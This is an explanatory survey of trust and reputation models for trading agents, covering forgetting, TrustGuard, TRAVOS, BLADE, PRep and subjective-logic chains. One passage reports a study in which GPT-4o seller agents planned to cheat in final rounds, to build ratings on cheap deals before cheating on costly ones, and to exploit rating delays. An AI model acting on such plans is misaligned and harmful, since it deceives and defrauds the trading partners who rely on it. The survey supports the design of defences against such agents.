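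Forgetting can greatly reduce the typical error (the square root of the average squared error). For the trustee that changes once in a hundred interactions, the error is about 0.14 with the best λ and 0.38 with no forgetting. But a λ that suits one trustee can be poor for another. Using 0.6 for the trustee that changes once in a thousand interactions more than doubles its typical error, from 0.08 to 0.19. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that forgetting is sensible only when changes are fairly rare, and that choosing λ needs care even then. A buyer usually doesn't know how often its suppliers change, so it can't easily tell which λ to use.

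### Trustees with hidden states

A truster could instead model the changes directly. The switching trustee in this analysis is a hidden Markov model, with a set of states, probabilities of moving between them, and a probability of success in each. The states are hidden because the truster sees only good and bad outcomes and has to infer which state produced them.

ElSalamouny and colleagues give an example with two states. In the good state, the trustee succeeds 95 per cent of the time and has a 1 per cent chance of switching to the bad state after each interaction. In the bad state, it succeeds 5 per cent of the time and has a 25 per cent chance of switching back. After each outcome, the truster uses Bayes' rule to update its probability that the trustee is in the good state, then adjusts for the chance that the trustee has just switched. It predicts the next outcome by averaging the two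 success rates, weighted by the result. The table compares these predictions with the beta score for λ = 0.9.

| Latest outcome | Hidden Markov prediction | Beta score, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, after a long good run | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| First failure | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Second failure | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Third failure | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Good again | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Under the hidden Markov model, a single failure is probably bad luck, but a second suggests that the supplier's behaviour has changed. One good delivery then nearly restores the prediction, because a success is very unlikely in the bad state. An honest supplier therefore recovers from an isolated mistake much faster than it would under forgetting.

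The truster has to know or learn all these probabilities, which is difficult. The beta model has one unknown per trustee. A hidden Markov model with two states has five, counting the chance of starting in each state, and one with four states has nineteen. Efficient algorithms can estimate them, but only with data from every state. In the two-state example, if a supplier started in the good state, there is a 45 per cent chance that it never entered the bad one during a buyer's eighty deliveries. If it did, a typical stay there lasts four deliveries, which is little evidence for estimating a success rate. Eight deliveries, as for B, are far too few unless the buyer uses probabilities from similar suppliers.

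The model also assumes that the trustee switches by chance. A supplier that chooses when to cheat will switch when cheating pays most.

### Building a score in order to exploit it

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had obtained good ratings by rating each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying, and the sale fell through. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset that its owner can cash in through one large fraud.

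Forgetting limits this strategy but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the buyer orders from any supplier that scores at least 0.80. A supplier with 100 good deliveries could cheat 24 times in a row before an unweighted score fell below that level. With λ = 0.9 it could cheat only once, because a second bad delivery in a row would lower its score to 0.76. But it could then cheat on every twelfth order without ever falling below 0.80. If the twelfth order is always the expensive one, the buyer does badly even though the supplier's score stays acceptable.

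*Tempting the Agent* (2026) makes a similar point with an economic model of markets of AI agents. An agent that cheats and keeps its identity gets a new score that mixes the old one with the bad feedback. If the feedback has a weight of 0.1, a score of 0.90 falls only to 0.81. The agent also keeps much of its "maturity", a separate measure of the depth of its record. It would lose both its score and its maturity by returning under a new name, so a cheat with a long record may do better to keep its identity.

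*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such plans in language-model agents. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The sellers were instructed to maximise profit and knew how many rounds there would be. When the researchers probed the sellers' intentions, they found that every seller planned to exploit the final rounds. They also found plans to earn a good rating on cheap deals and then cheat on costly ones in 23.2 per cent of cases, and plans to exploit the delay before bad ratings appeared in 16.2 per cent.

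This is good evidence that such agents notice the opportunity, but weaker evidence about how well a score restrains them. The buyers had so much money that every product sold whatever the seller's rating, so sellers lost nothing by having a bad score. A seller earned $6 by passing off a poor product as a good one and $4 by selling a good one honestly. The final round is a problem for any scoring rule, because a seller that is about to leave no longer needs its score. A deposit works differently because the seller loses it at once. When Lei and colleagues let sellers back their claims with a deposit, misdescribed sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run.

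### Penalising fluctuation

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, designed a score for peer-to-peer networks in which some members alternate between building a reputation and "milking" it. They borrowed the formula from the controllers that engineers use to keep machines steady:

trust value = α × R + β × H + γ × (R − H)

R is the trustee's average rating in the current period, and H is its average over a fixed number of earlier periods. The last term measures how far current behaviour departs from the trustee's history, and its weight γ is larger for a fall than for a rise. With their experimental settings (α = 0.2, β = 0.8, and γ = 0.2 for falls and 0.05 for rises), a trustee with a perfect history drops from 1 to 0.60 after one wholly bad period, while a trustee with a wholly bad history climbs only from 0 to 0.25 after one perfect period. They recommend making γ for falls larger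 than β, which would penalise falls more heavily than these settings do.

Srivatsa and colleagues measured the penalty on a cheat as the amount by which its behaviour exceeds its trust value, on average over time. A plain average imposes almost no penalty because it lags behind the cheat's behaviour in both directions, so the undeserved trust when behaviour worsens cancels the missing trust when it improves. In simulations with about 1,024 members, in which the cheats switched behaviour every ten periods, TrustGuard imposed a real penalty that grew with the length of the history. For histories of 5, 10 and 15 periods, the penalties were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. Some of that increase may come from α and β, which also differed between the short-history and long-history runs.

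A dishonest agent that knows how many past periods the score covers can time its switches between good and bad behaviour to match. Srivatsa and colleagues found that this strategy takes the agent the least effort. With a plain history of ten periods, an agent that had misbehaved for 100 periods could restore its score by behaving well for ten. A longer history slows this down but takes more storage, so they summarise older periods in progressively larger blocks, which lets eight stored numbers cover about 256 periods.

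The economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas had argued that feedback from the most recent period is enough. Srivatsa and colleagues reply that this result assumes error-free feedback and fully rational members. Without those assumptions, a score based on one period would change sharply with every mistake. Their reply is reasonable, but their experiments on switching behaviour measure the penalty for cheats but not for honest members that make mistakes.

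That effect depends heavily on how H is averaged. Srivatsa and colleagues favour a pessimistic average that weights each period by 1 ÷ R, so that bad periods dominate. If a supplier has nine perfect periods and one in which a flood ruins nine deliveries out of ten, its plain average is 0.91 but its pessimistic average is 0.53. It would get the same scores if the failures were due to fraud.

### Weighting by value and by direction

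Weighting each deal by its size, as Jøsang and Ismail propose, offers some protection against a supplier that behaves well on small orders and cheats on a large one. Suppose a supplier makes twenty good deliveries worth $10 each and then cheats on an order worth $1,000. If every deal counts equally, the supplier's score is still 0.91. If each $10 counts as one unit of evidence, the score falls to 0.17.

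By then, though, the buyer has lost its $1,000. Just before the fraud, the supplier scored 0.95 under both methods, because each of the twenty small deals counted as a full unit of evidence. To be warned in time, the buyer has to weight past deals by their size relative to the one it is considering. If $1,000 counts as one unit, the twenty small deals add up to only 0.2, and the supplier scores 0.55, barely better than a stranger. An honest small supplier with the same record also scores 0.55, and it can't improve much until someone risks a large order on it. If it then fails on that order by accident, its score falls as much as the cheat's.

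The buyer could also forget bad outcomes more slowly than good ones, for example by using λ = 0.9 for good deliveries and 0.98 for bad ones. A cheat's score then takes far longer to recover after each fraud, but the score of an honest supplier that succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time settles at about 0.57. The score no longer estimates the probability of a good delivery. It can still rank suppliers if they all have similar amounts of business, but a buyer that multiplies it by the value of an order will get the wrong expected value.

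### When the model behind the name is replaced

An agent's owner can replace its language model or rewrite its instructions without changing its name or record. Many systems store an agent's memory and profile outside the model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) questions whether a new model can simply take over using them, and tests whether the agent's compliance changes when only the model is replaced. It cites an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which memories in a fixed format transferred reliably. With compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 percentage points, up or down depending on which model replaced which.

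The inherited memory can also hide the change. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) swapped models partway through tasks that ran over several sessions. In one web-shopping test, a large Qwen model scored about 50 points higher than a small one when each worked from its own history. When the small model took over the large one's history, it scored about 35 points higher than it had with its own. The shifts were smaller, but mostly in the same direction, when the researchers compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures. A truster watching the first results after such a swap might therefore see a modest decline and underestimate how much weaker the new model is on its own.

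If an owner announces a replacement, the truster can forget much of the old evidence at once. Suppose C reports that it has a new model, and the buyer cuts the weight of old evidence to a tenth. C's seventy good deliveries and ten bad ones become seven and one, the same as B's record, and its score falls from 0.87 to 0.80. The tenth is a guess, and the rule gives owners a reason to hide replacements, including improvements. If C says nothing, the buyer has to rely on ordinary forgetting. With λ = 0.9, its score for C will move about halfway to the new level in seven deliveries.

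## How do agents use what other agents report?

The buyer has no record of D, but D's other customers may have one. If they act as witnesses, the buyer can use their reports instead. Reports can also help with B, since eight deliveries are not many.

Unlike the buyer's own log, a report may be false. Teacy (2006), in *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources*, says a report may be unreliable because the witness is lying or because it sees the world differently from the truster. Haghpanah and desJardins (2012), in *PRep*, add that a witness may hide a partner's faults because it fears retaliation or hopes for a good rating in return, or it may want to ruin a competitor. They note that 99 per cent of the ratings on eBay were positive.

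### Adding up the reports

The simplest method is to ask each witness for its evidence counts and add them up. Suppose three customers report their deliveries from D: the first had 4 good and 1 bad, the second 9 and 3, and the third 2 and 1. The total is 15 good and 5 bad, so D's score rises from 0.50 to 16/22, or 0.73. If the buyer has had deliveries from D, it adds those too. The result is roughly an average of the witnesses' success rates, weighted by how many deliveries each has seen. The buyer could not compute this from the witnesses' scores alone.

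In the TRAVOS paper, Teacy and colleagues point out that pooling reports gives the same score and confidence as if the truster had seen every outcome itself, but only if the trustee treats everyone alike and the witnesses report truthfully and judge success as the truster does. If D gives large customers priority, their true reports can still mislead a small buyer. A customer that doesn't mind waiting will count a late delivery as a success.

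The reports must also be independent. If one of B's customers reports seven good deliveries and one bad, and a second customer repeats the first one's report, the buyer will count sixteen deliveries instead of eight. B's score becomes 0.83 instead of 0.80, and the buyer grows more confident without learning anything new. One precaution is to let witnesses share only what they have observed themselves, though a witness can still present hearsay as its own experience.

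Pooling is especially vulnerable to lies about quantity. If a fourth witness claims 5,000 good deliveries from D, D's score jumps from 0.73 to 0.999, and if it claims 5,000 bad ones, the score falls to 0.003. In either case, the three honest witnesses' reports hardly affect the score. In *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*, Teacy, Luck and colleagues describe a provider that adds a million invented successes to 100 genuine reports, which raises its score above 0.9999 however bad the genuine reports are.

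A truster could limit the damage from bad reports by giving all witness reports less weight. In FIRE, witness reports are one of four sources of information, alongside the truster's own experience, the roles that agents play and references that the trustee supplies. To find witnesses, the truster asks its neighbours, which pass the request on to their own neighbours until the truster has enough information. Taylor and colleagues note that FIRE can control how much witness reports affect the final score, but that this can lead it to ignore reliable reports unfairly.

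### Comparing reports with each other

One approach is to filter reports using only their content. Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added such a filter to the beta system in 2004. As Taylor and colleagues describe it, the filter compares the score implied by each report with the score from all the reports combined, removes the outliers, and repeats this with the remaining reports.

The filter relies on most witnesses being honest, and it can fail even when they are. If D treats only a few customers badly, their reports will be accurate but unusual, so the filter may discard the reports the buyer most needs. If D has never delivered to anyone, every report about it is made up, and the filter will keep whichever version is most common. If the combined score weights witnesses by their claimed counts, the witness that claimed 5,000 good deliveries will almost entirely determine the score, and the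 three honest reports will become the outliers.

In *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004) compare each report with what the truster already believes. They designed their system for networks where devices pass on each other's messages or files, but some don't do their share. In their deviation test, a report fails if the score it implies differs from the truster's current score by at least a fixed threshold. If the report passes, the truster adds a small fraction of it to its own record.

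Suppose the buyer sets the threshold at 0.2 and the fraction at a tenth. Its posterior for B is Beta(8, 2), which gives a score of 0.80. If a witness reports 10 good and 10 bad deliveries from B, the report implies a score of 0.50. That differs from the buyer's score by 0.30, so the report fails. A report of 13 good and 5 bad deliveries implies Beta(14, 6) and a score of 0.70, which differs by only 0.10 and passes. The buyer adds a tenth of Beta(14, 6) to Beta(8, 2) to get Beta(9.4, 2.6), which lowers B's score to 0.78.

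This test doesn't need an honest majority, but it works badly when the truster knows little, which is when the truster most needs reports. The buyer's score for D is 0.50 only because the buyer has no evidence. An accurate report of 90 good deliveries and 10 bad would fail the test, while a vague or middling one would pass.

If supplier C starts to cheat, its first victim has a similar problem, because the victim's report will contradict everything the buyer knows about C. Buchegger and Le Boudec argue that punishing such a witness would discourage the reports that the system most needs, so they only reduce the influence of a witness whose reports often fail the test. They also let the buyer accept a report that fails the test if the witness has a good enough record, so an established witness can warn the buyer about C but a newcomer can't.

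A careful liar can keep its reports just inside the threshold. Buchegger and Le Boudec argue that such lies have little effect, because each accepted report moves the score only slightly and the truster considers each witness's reports only occasionally. This is true of a single lie, but the test uses the current score, which earlier lies may already have moved. A patient group of liars could therefore shift the score step by step if the truster had little new experience of its own.

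In tests of the system on a simulated network of 50 devices, using reports with a weight of a tenth considerably shortened the time honest devices took to identify all the misbehaving ones, compared with relying on direct experience alone. False accusations reportedly stayed low in tests with 10, 50 and 90 per cent of devices lying.

### A good supplier can be a bad witness

The buyer could use its score for C to decide how far to believe C's reports about D. Jøsang and Ismail's beta system discounts reports this way, according to the reputation of the agent that sends them. Buchegger and Le Boudec object that an agent that lies about others can still perform normally itself. C makes good deliveries 87.5 per cent of the time, but it competes with D for orders and so has a reason to understate D's reliability. Its eighty deliveries are not evidence of whether it would do so. An unreliable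 supplier may also describe its rivals accurately.

Buchegger and Le Boudec keep two ratings for each agent, one for how it performs and one for how honestly it reports. This seems clearly right, but the second rating starts empty, even if a buyer has traded with the agent for years. The buyer has to build it from the agent's past reports.

In their system, the truster does this by counting how often a witness's reports fail the deviation test. This measures whether the witness agrees with the truster's current opinion, which may be wrong. Checking reports against later outcomes is a better test. For example, a buyer that orders from a supplier after a witness praised it can compare the praise with the deliveries. In *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, Yu and Singh (2003) had already taken a weighted majority of witnesses' ratings, giving more weight to witnesses that had successfully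 predicted other agents' reputations.

### How TRAVOS discounts a report

TRAVOS estimates how likely a witness's report is to be accurate, then shrinks the report accordingly. Suppose a witness tells the buyer it has had 90 good deliveries and 10 bad ones from D. This report implies a Beta(91, 11) distribution and a score of 0.89.

To estimate a report's accuracy, the buyer needs to know what happened after similar reports from the same witness. It will rarely have seen an identical one, so TRAVOS divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and treats reports with scores in the same interval as alike. With five intervals, a score of 0.89 falls between 0.8 and 1. The buyer looks up every order it placed after this witness gave a supplier a score in that interval. Suppose six of those orders went well and one went badly.

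These outcomes give the posterior Beta(7, 2). The witness's accuracy is the area under this curve between 0.8 and 1, which is 0.497. So when this witness says that a supplier succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time, there is about an even chance that it is right. If the buyer had no orders to look up, it would use the flat line, and the accuracy would be 0.2, the width of the interval.

The buyer then moves the report towards the flat line, which represents no information. It does this separately for the mean of the curve and for its standard deviation, which measures how broad it is. The flat line has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289:

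adjusted mean = 0.5 + accuracy × (reported mean − 0.5)

adjusted deviation = 0.289 + accuracy × (reported deviation − 0.289)

The reported curve has a mean of 0.892 and a standard deviation of 0.031. With an accuracy of 0.5, both move halfway, to 0.696 and 0.160. The last step is to find the beta distribution with this mean and deviation. Its two parameters add up to

adjusted mean × (1 − adjusted mean) ÷ adjusted deviation² − 1

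which is 7.3 here. Multiplying 7.3 by 0.696 and by 0.304 gives the parameters 5.1 and 2.2. The prior accounts for 1 of each, so the report now counts as about 4.1 good deliveries and 1.2 bad. The buyer adds these to its pool as if it had seen them itself. If it has no other reports, D's score is 0.70, which puts D behind B. Taken at face value, the report would have put D ahead of C.

A witness gains little by inflating its counts, because the standard deviation of a large report is already close to zero. The table shows how many good and bad deliveries remain after discounting.

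| Accuracy of the witness | Report of 90 good, 10 bad | Report of 9,000 good, 1,000 bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no history) | 0.9 good, 0.4 bad | 1.1 good, 0.5 bad |
| 0.5 | 4.1 good, 1.2 bad | 5.2 good, 1.7 bad |
| 0.8 | 16 good, 3 bad | 32 good, 6 bad |
| 0.95 | 49 good, 6 bad | 309 good, 41 bad |

A witness with an accuracy of 0.5 adds less than two deliveries to the total by claiming a hundred times as much evidence. The report from the new witness that claimed 5,000 good deliveries from D and no bad ones would count as 1.1 good deliveries and 0.4 bad ones. Only a witness with an accuracy close to 1 can gain much by exaggerating.

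Discounting also changes the proportion of good deliveries, which is harder to defend. At an accuracy of 0.5, the report's success rate falls from 90 to 77 per cent. If fifty witnesses with that accuracy independently reported 90 good deliveries and 10 bad, the pooled rate would still be about 77 per cent. Teacy and colleagues change the proportion because a truster with only one doubtful report would otherwise have to believe it. This reason is weaker when fifty independent reports agree.

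The intervals can also make an honest witness look inaccurate. Suppose the witness reports only on suppliers that succeed exactly 80 per cent of the time. The outcomes will cluster around 0.8, on the border between two intervals, so on average about half of the area will fall in the wrong one. The witness's accuracy will therefore average only about 0.5, however long it tells the truth. Wider intervals make this rarer, but they also make witnesses look more accurate than they are. With a single interval, every witness would have an accuracy of 1. Wang and colleagues criticise the need to tune the number of intervals by hand.

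### Testing TRAVOS against liars

Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with the filtered beta system in a simulated market with 20 witnesses and 101 providers, whose success probabilities ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The truster had no experience of the providers, so it had to rely on reports. In separate runs, none, half or all of the witnesses were liars. Liars inverted their evidence, so one whose experience implied a score of 0.9 reported 0.1. The researchers measured the average gap between the truster's scores and the true probabilities over 50 independent episodes for each mix of witnesses. The benchmark was a truster that gave every provider 0.5, which has an average error of about 0.25.

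TRAVOS had an error equal to or lower than the filtered beta system's whenever any witnesses lied. Its error also fell as the truster gained experience with the witnesses, while the filtered system's error stayed the same because that system keeps no record of who said what. Both did better than the benchmark when half of the witnesses lied. When all of them lied, both did worse than assuming 0.5 for everyone, though TRAVOS had the smaller error.

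This last result occurs even though TRAVOS gives new witnesses' reports little weight, because many lightly weighted reports add up. Suppose twenty new witnesses each claim 90 good deliveries and 10 bad ones from a supplier that actually fails nine times out of ten. TRAVOS counts each report as only about 0.9 good deliveries and 0.4 bad ones, but together the reports give the supplier a score of 0.68.

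The researchers also tested witnesses that made random errors instead of lying. TRAVOS usually did better than the filter with these witnesses too, but the filter had a small advantage when all the witnesses were noisy and the truster had fewer than ten past interactions with each of them. Random errors tend to cancel out, so the average of the reports was still fairly accurate, and removing the most extreme reports probably helped.

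In another experiment, the truster also had some direct experience of the providers. Using reports temporarily made its scores worse than using direct experience alone when half of the witnesses lied and it had only ten past interactions with each witness. The effect disappeared with twenty interactions per witness. TRAVOS needs a fair number of checked reports from each witness, and it spreads them over five intervals, so a buyer that has just entered the market cannot accurately judge how much to discount each witness's reports.

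The simulation suits TRAVOS in that its lying agents lie in the same way about every provider, so their past reports are a good guide to their next ones.

### Updating trust in a witness

Wang and colleagues treat giving information as a service, so the truster keeps a good count and a bad count for each witness, as it does for each supplier. It updates these counts after checking a report against its own experience. Reports are usually only partly accurate, so each one adds a fraction to both counts.

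Let p be the success rate that the truster has observed for the supplier, and let m and v be the mean and variance of the beta distribution that the report implies. The report's accuracy is

q = 1 − √((p − m)² + v)

The first term under the root penalises a report for being wrong, and the second for being vague. The truster then updates its counts for the witness, with a forgetting factor λ:

good ← λ × good + c × c′ × q

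bad ← λ × bad + c × c′ × (1 − q)

Here c is the certainty of the truster's own evidence about the supplier, and c′ is the certainty of the report, both on Wang and Singh's measure. If the truster has seen little of the supplier, it can't judge the report, so the counts hardly change. If the witness admitted that it knew little, a mistake only slightly lowers the truster's trust in it.

For example, suppose a supplier has made ten good deliveries to the buyer and no bad ones. One witness had reported a single bad delivery from this supplier, and another had reported a hundred. The update adds 0.13 to the first witness's bad count and 0.67 to the second's, because both reports were too negative but the second expressed more certainty.

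Wang and colleagues rejected two simpler measures because they became too strict as evidence accumulated. For example, if a supplier's true record is 800 good outcomes and 200 bad, a witness who reports 19 good and 6 bad implies a success rate of 76 per cent, when the true rate is 80. One of the rejected measures adds 0.06 to the witness's good count and 0.58 to its bad count. The formula above adds 0.53 and 0.06, which is more sensible because the report was nearly right.

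They tested the update with two witnesses and a supplier that succeeded 90 per cent of the time. One witness was honest throughout, and the other became dishonest after 50 time steps. The truster's estimate for the supplier dropped to about 0.71, then recovered to 0.88 in about five steps. Its trust in the dishonest witness fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in about ten steps. In their other tests, though, the truster had 50 interactions with the supplier in every step. If the same was true here, it needed several hundred interactions to learn that the witness was dishonest. By then it would have so much experience of this supplier that it would hardly need a witness, but it would also know not to believe that witness about other suppliers.

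The method probably deters exaggeration less well than one simulation suggests. In that simulation, a witness inflates its evidence, for example by reporting 40 good outcomes and 10 bad when it has seen 4 and 1, and the truster comes to trust it less. But if the supplier's true success rate is 80 per cent, the formula gives the honest report an accuracy of 0.82 and the inflated one 0.94, because the inflated one is less vague. It also gives the inflated report a higher certainty, and so more weight. A witness that reports the right proportion therefore earns more trust by exaggerating, and the formula lowers trust for exaggeration only when the proportion is wrong.

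### Correcting reports instead of discarding them

Discounting wastes information when a witness is wrong in a consistent way. A witness that always reports the opposite of the truth is as useful as an honest one, once the truster knows that the reports are reversed. In the all-liars test, a truster that inverted every report would have had nearly perfect scores, but TRAVOS could only learn to ignore the reports.

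*Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) presents BLADE, a model that learns what each witness's ratings mean. The truster estimates how likely each witness is to give each rating, given what the seller actually did. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer the seller's likely behaviour from a new rating.

In one example, a buyer has received nine on-time deliveries and one late delivery from a seller. A witness rates the same seller "unsatisfied" nine times and "satisfied" once. The buyer concludes that this witness tends to say "unsatisfied" when a delivery is on time. The witness then rates a second seller, which the buyer has never used, "satisfied" nine times and "unsatisfied" once, so the buyer infers that the second seller is usually late.

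BLADE handles both deception and differences in taste because it doesn't depend on why the witness rates sellers this way. The witness may be lying, or it may care mostly about the condition of the goods, which slow sellers may happen to pack better.

Regan and colleagues tested BLADE against TRAVOS and the filtered beta system with 20 witnesses and 22 sellers, half of which the buyer had dealt with before. Witnesses either told the truth or reported the opposite. As the share of deceptive witnesses grew from none to all, the errors of TRAVOS and the filter rose, but BLADE's stayed the same. When they replaced the liars with witnesses that made large random errors, BLADE did only about as well as the others, because no method can recover information that a random report doesn't contain.

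Haghpanah and desJardins criticise BLADE for working well only with witnesses that are extremely honest or extremely dishonest, and for discounting a witness that is honest 70 per cent of the time. This is partly unfair, because it is correct to give less weight to each of that witness's ratings. If the witness reverses 30 per cent of its ratings at random, a supplier that succeeds 80 per cent of the time will appear to succeed 62 per cent of the time. The buyer can correct for this, but it needs about nine times as many ratings to reach the same precision.

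Their own model, PRep, assumes that witnesses are biased in one direction. An optimistic witness changes each bad outcome into a good one with some fixed probability, and a pessimistic witness does the reverse. The truster compares a witness's report about one partner with its own experience of that partner, and works out which of fifteen types the witness most probably is: honest, or optimistic or pessimistic to one of seven degrees. It can then correct the witness's other reports. For an optimistic witness with bias ω that reports on n outcomes,

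true good outcomes = (reported good outcomes − ω × n) ÷ (1 − ω)

If ω is 0.4, a report of 88 good deliveries out of 100 becomes (88 − 40) ÷ 0.6, or 80.

Haghpanah and desJardins tested PRep in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. With ten witnesses and ten rounds of direct experience, its average error in estimating a partner's competence was 0.043, compared with 0.078 for TRAVOS. The truster's average payoff per round rose from 2.09 to 2.26. The advantage shrank as the truster gained direct experience and was gone by about 30 rounds. The simulated witnesses had exactly the kind of bias that PRep is designed to detect, so the gain would probably be smaller with witnesses that distort their reports in other ways.

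Teacy and colleagues later proposed HABIT, which makes fewer assumptions about the form of reports. Its lower layer describes how each supplier behaves towards each agent that deals with it. Its upper layer describes how these descriptions are related, for example how the buyer's experience of a supplier relates to a particular witness's reports about it. If the witness has given three stars to suppliers that the buyer would give five, and now gives D three stars, the buyer can expect D to be excellent. TRAVOS would treat the difference as a sign of unreliability and might ignore the witness completely.

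With HABIT, a buyer that records delivery times in days can learn from a witness that gives stars, as long as the two measures are correlated. BLADE can also handle different rating scales, but only those with a limited number of levels. HABIT doesn't need a separate rule to give less influence to reports based on few outcomes, because such reports already imply broad probability curves. In tests on discrete ratings, it was up to twice as accurate as BLADE at predicting how much a truster would gain from dealing with a trustee. However, HABIT requires more work from the designer, who has to choose probability distributions for both layers.

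The truster can also ask witnesses for facts instead of ratings, such as the promised and actual delivery dates, and judge those facts by its own standards. Witnesses' tastes then don't affect the judgment, but Teacy and colleagues note that witnesses may not want to reveal so much about their business. Witnesses can also still invent the facts.

### Learning a witness's habits takes shared suppliers

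All the models that correct witnesses' reports need the buyer and the witness to have dealt with some of the same suppliers, and those suppliers must vary in reliability. If the two agents share only suppliers that always deliver, the buyer can't learn what the witness says about bad ones.

Haghpanah and desJardins had trouble telling optimistic witnesses from honest ones, because both give the same report on a partner that always cooperates. In a test with 100 witnesses, their model, PRep, classed about 28 as honest when only about 7 were. Reports on several different partners would help to separate the two kinds of witness. Regan and colleagues avoided the problem in their test because the 11 known sellers ranged from always bad to always good.

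In the running example, the buyer and any witness have dealt with at most two of the same suppliers, B and C, which have the same success rate. The buyer could learn whether a witness is too harsh or too generous about suppliers that usually deliver, but not how the witness would describe one that usually fails, as D may.

A witness may also lie selectively. TRAVOS, BLADE and PRep all assume that a witness's reports on suppliers the buyer has used are a guide to its reports on other suppliers. PRep explicitly assumes that a witness has the same bias towards every supplier and doesn't know whether the buyer has already dealt with the one it is asking about. If a witness does know, it can tell the truth about B and C, which the buyer can check, and lie about D, which the buyer can't. The buyer can make this harder by not revealing which suppliers it has used and by asking about several at once.

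That precaution doesn't help if the witness has a special interest in D. Regan and colleagues consider a witness that reports consistently on every seller except the one it colludes with. A buyer using BLADE will trust this witness and give its false report full weight. They expect the effect to be small because the buyer will consult many other witnesses. This is reasonable if most of the others are independent of D, but it again assumes an honest majority, an assumption that judging witnesses by their records was meant to avoid. Some designers therefore try to give witnesses a reason to be honest, for instance by rewarding those whose reports match later ones.

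## How can trust pass through a chain or network of agents?

The buyer may not know any of D's customers, but it may know an agent that knows one and could pass on what that customer says about D. The buyer would then rely on the customer to judge D fairly, and on the agent in the middle to know which customers to believe.

### When does trust carry over?

Trust is transitive if A's trust in B and B's trust in C together give A a reason to trust C, but often they don't. In an example from *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007), Alice relies on Bob as a babysitter, while Bob relies on Eric as a mechanic. This gives Alice no reason to leave her child with Eric. It gives her a reason to take her car to him only if she also trusts Bob's advice about mechanics.

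Jøsang therefore separates functional trust, which is trusting someone to do a job, from referral trust, which is trusting someone to recommend others for it. In a valid chain, the last link is functional trust and every earlier link is referral trust. The job at the end must also fall within the scope of every earlier link. If Alice trusts Bob to recommend good mechanics, she can take his advice on who should change a wheel, but being a good judge of wheel-changers wouldn't make him a good judge of mechanics.

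The buyer's eighty deliveries from C are evidence only for functional trust, so they can't serve as the first link in a chain to D.

Jøsang treats referral trust as recursive, so trusting Bob to recommend a mechanic includes trusting him to recommend someone else who can recommend one. This lets one score cover chains of any length, but it assumes a lot, since Bob may know which mechanics are good without knowing whose recommendations to trust.

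### Discounting along a chain

Subjective logic, which represents trust as a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty that add up to 1, has an operator for computing trust along a chain. Suppose the buyer's opinion of a witness's recommendations is (b₁, d₁, u₁) and the witness's opinion of D is (b₂, d₂, u₂). The buyer's derived opinion of D is

belief = b₁ × b₂

disbelief = b₁ × d₂

uncertainty = d₁ + u₁ + b₁ × u₂

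The buyer multiplies the witness's belief and disbelief in D by its own belief in the witness, and the rest becomes uncertainty. If the witness has had seven good deliveries and one bad one from D, and the buyer has found seven of the witness's past recommendations right and one wrong, then the witness's opinion of D and the buyer's opinion of the witness are both (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The buyer's derived opinion of D is (0.49, 0.07, 0.44). The table extends the chain with more recommenders, assuming each agent trusts the next recommender to the same degree. The last column converts each opinion back into evidence counts.

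| Recommenders between the buyer and D's record | Derived opinion of D | Probability of a good delivery (base rate 0.5) | Equivalent number of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) | 0.80 | 8 |
| 1 | (0.49, 0.07, 0.44) | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0.34, 0.05, 0.61) | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| 3 | (0.24, 0.03, 0.73) | 0.60 | 0.8 |

With three recommenders, eight deliveries count for less with the buyer than one delivery of its own. Certainty falls quickly even when every link is strong. In *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, Jøsang and Bhuiyan (2008) calculate that a chain of three links, each with a belief of 0.9 and no disbelief, has a belief of 0.729 and an uncertainty of 0.271.

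Under this operator, praise from a witness the buyer distrusts leaves the buyer uncertain about D rather than suspicious. If the buyer's opinion of the witness is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the witness praises D with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the buyer's opinion of D is (0.08, 0.01, 0.91). In *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, Jøsang, Marsh and Pope (2006) also define a variant for witnesses that say the opposite of what they believe, which turns the same praise into (0.16, 0.65, 0.19), mostly disbelief. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope doubt that this variant makes sense for chains of more than two links, because the enemy of your enemy's enemy isn't necessarily your enemy.

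Another variant from Jøsang and colleagues discounts a witness's report by the witness's expected reliability, which includes the base rate, instead of by belief in the witness alone. It suits a stranger asking for directions in a town known for its honesty. But if the base rate is 0.99, the stranger becomes almost certain of whatever the first passer-by says, without any evidence about that person. Jøsang and colleagues concede that there may be no single operator that suits every situation.

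Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, object to the standard operator because it multiplies opinions, while the rule for pooling reports adds evidence. This mismatch makes the result depend on whether a witness reports its evidence all at once or in parts. In the example above, the witness's eight deliveries count as 2.5 if it reports them together, but as 4.9 if it sends eight separate reports and the buyer discounts each before adding them up.

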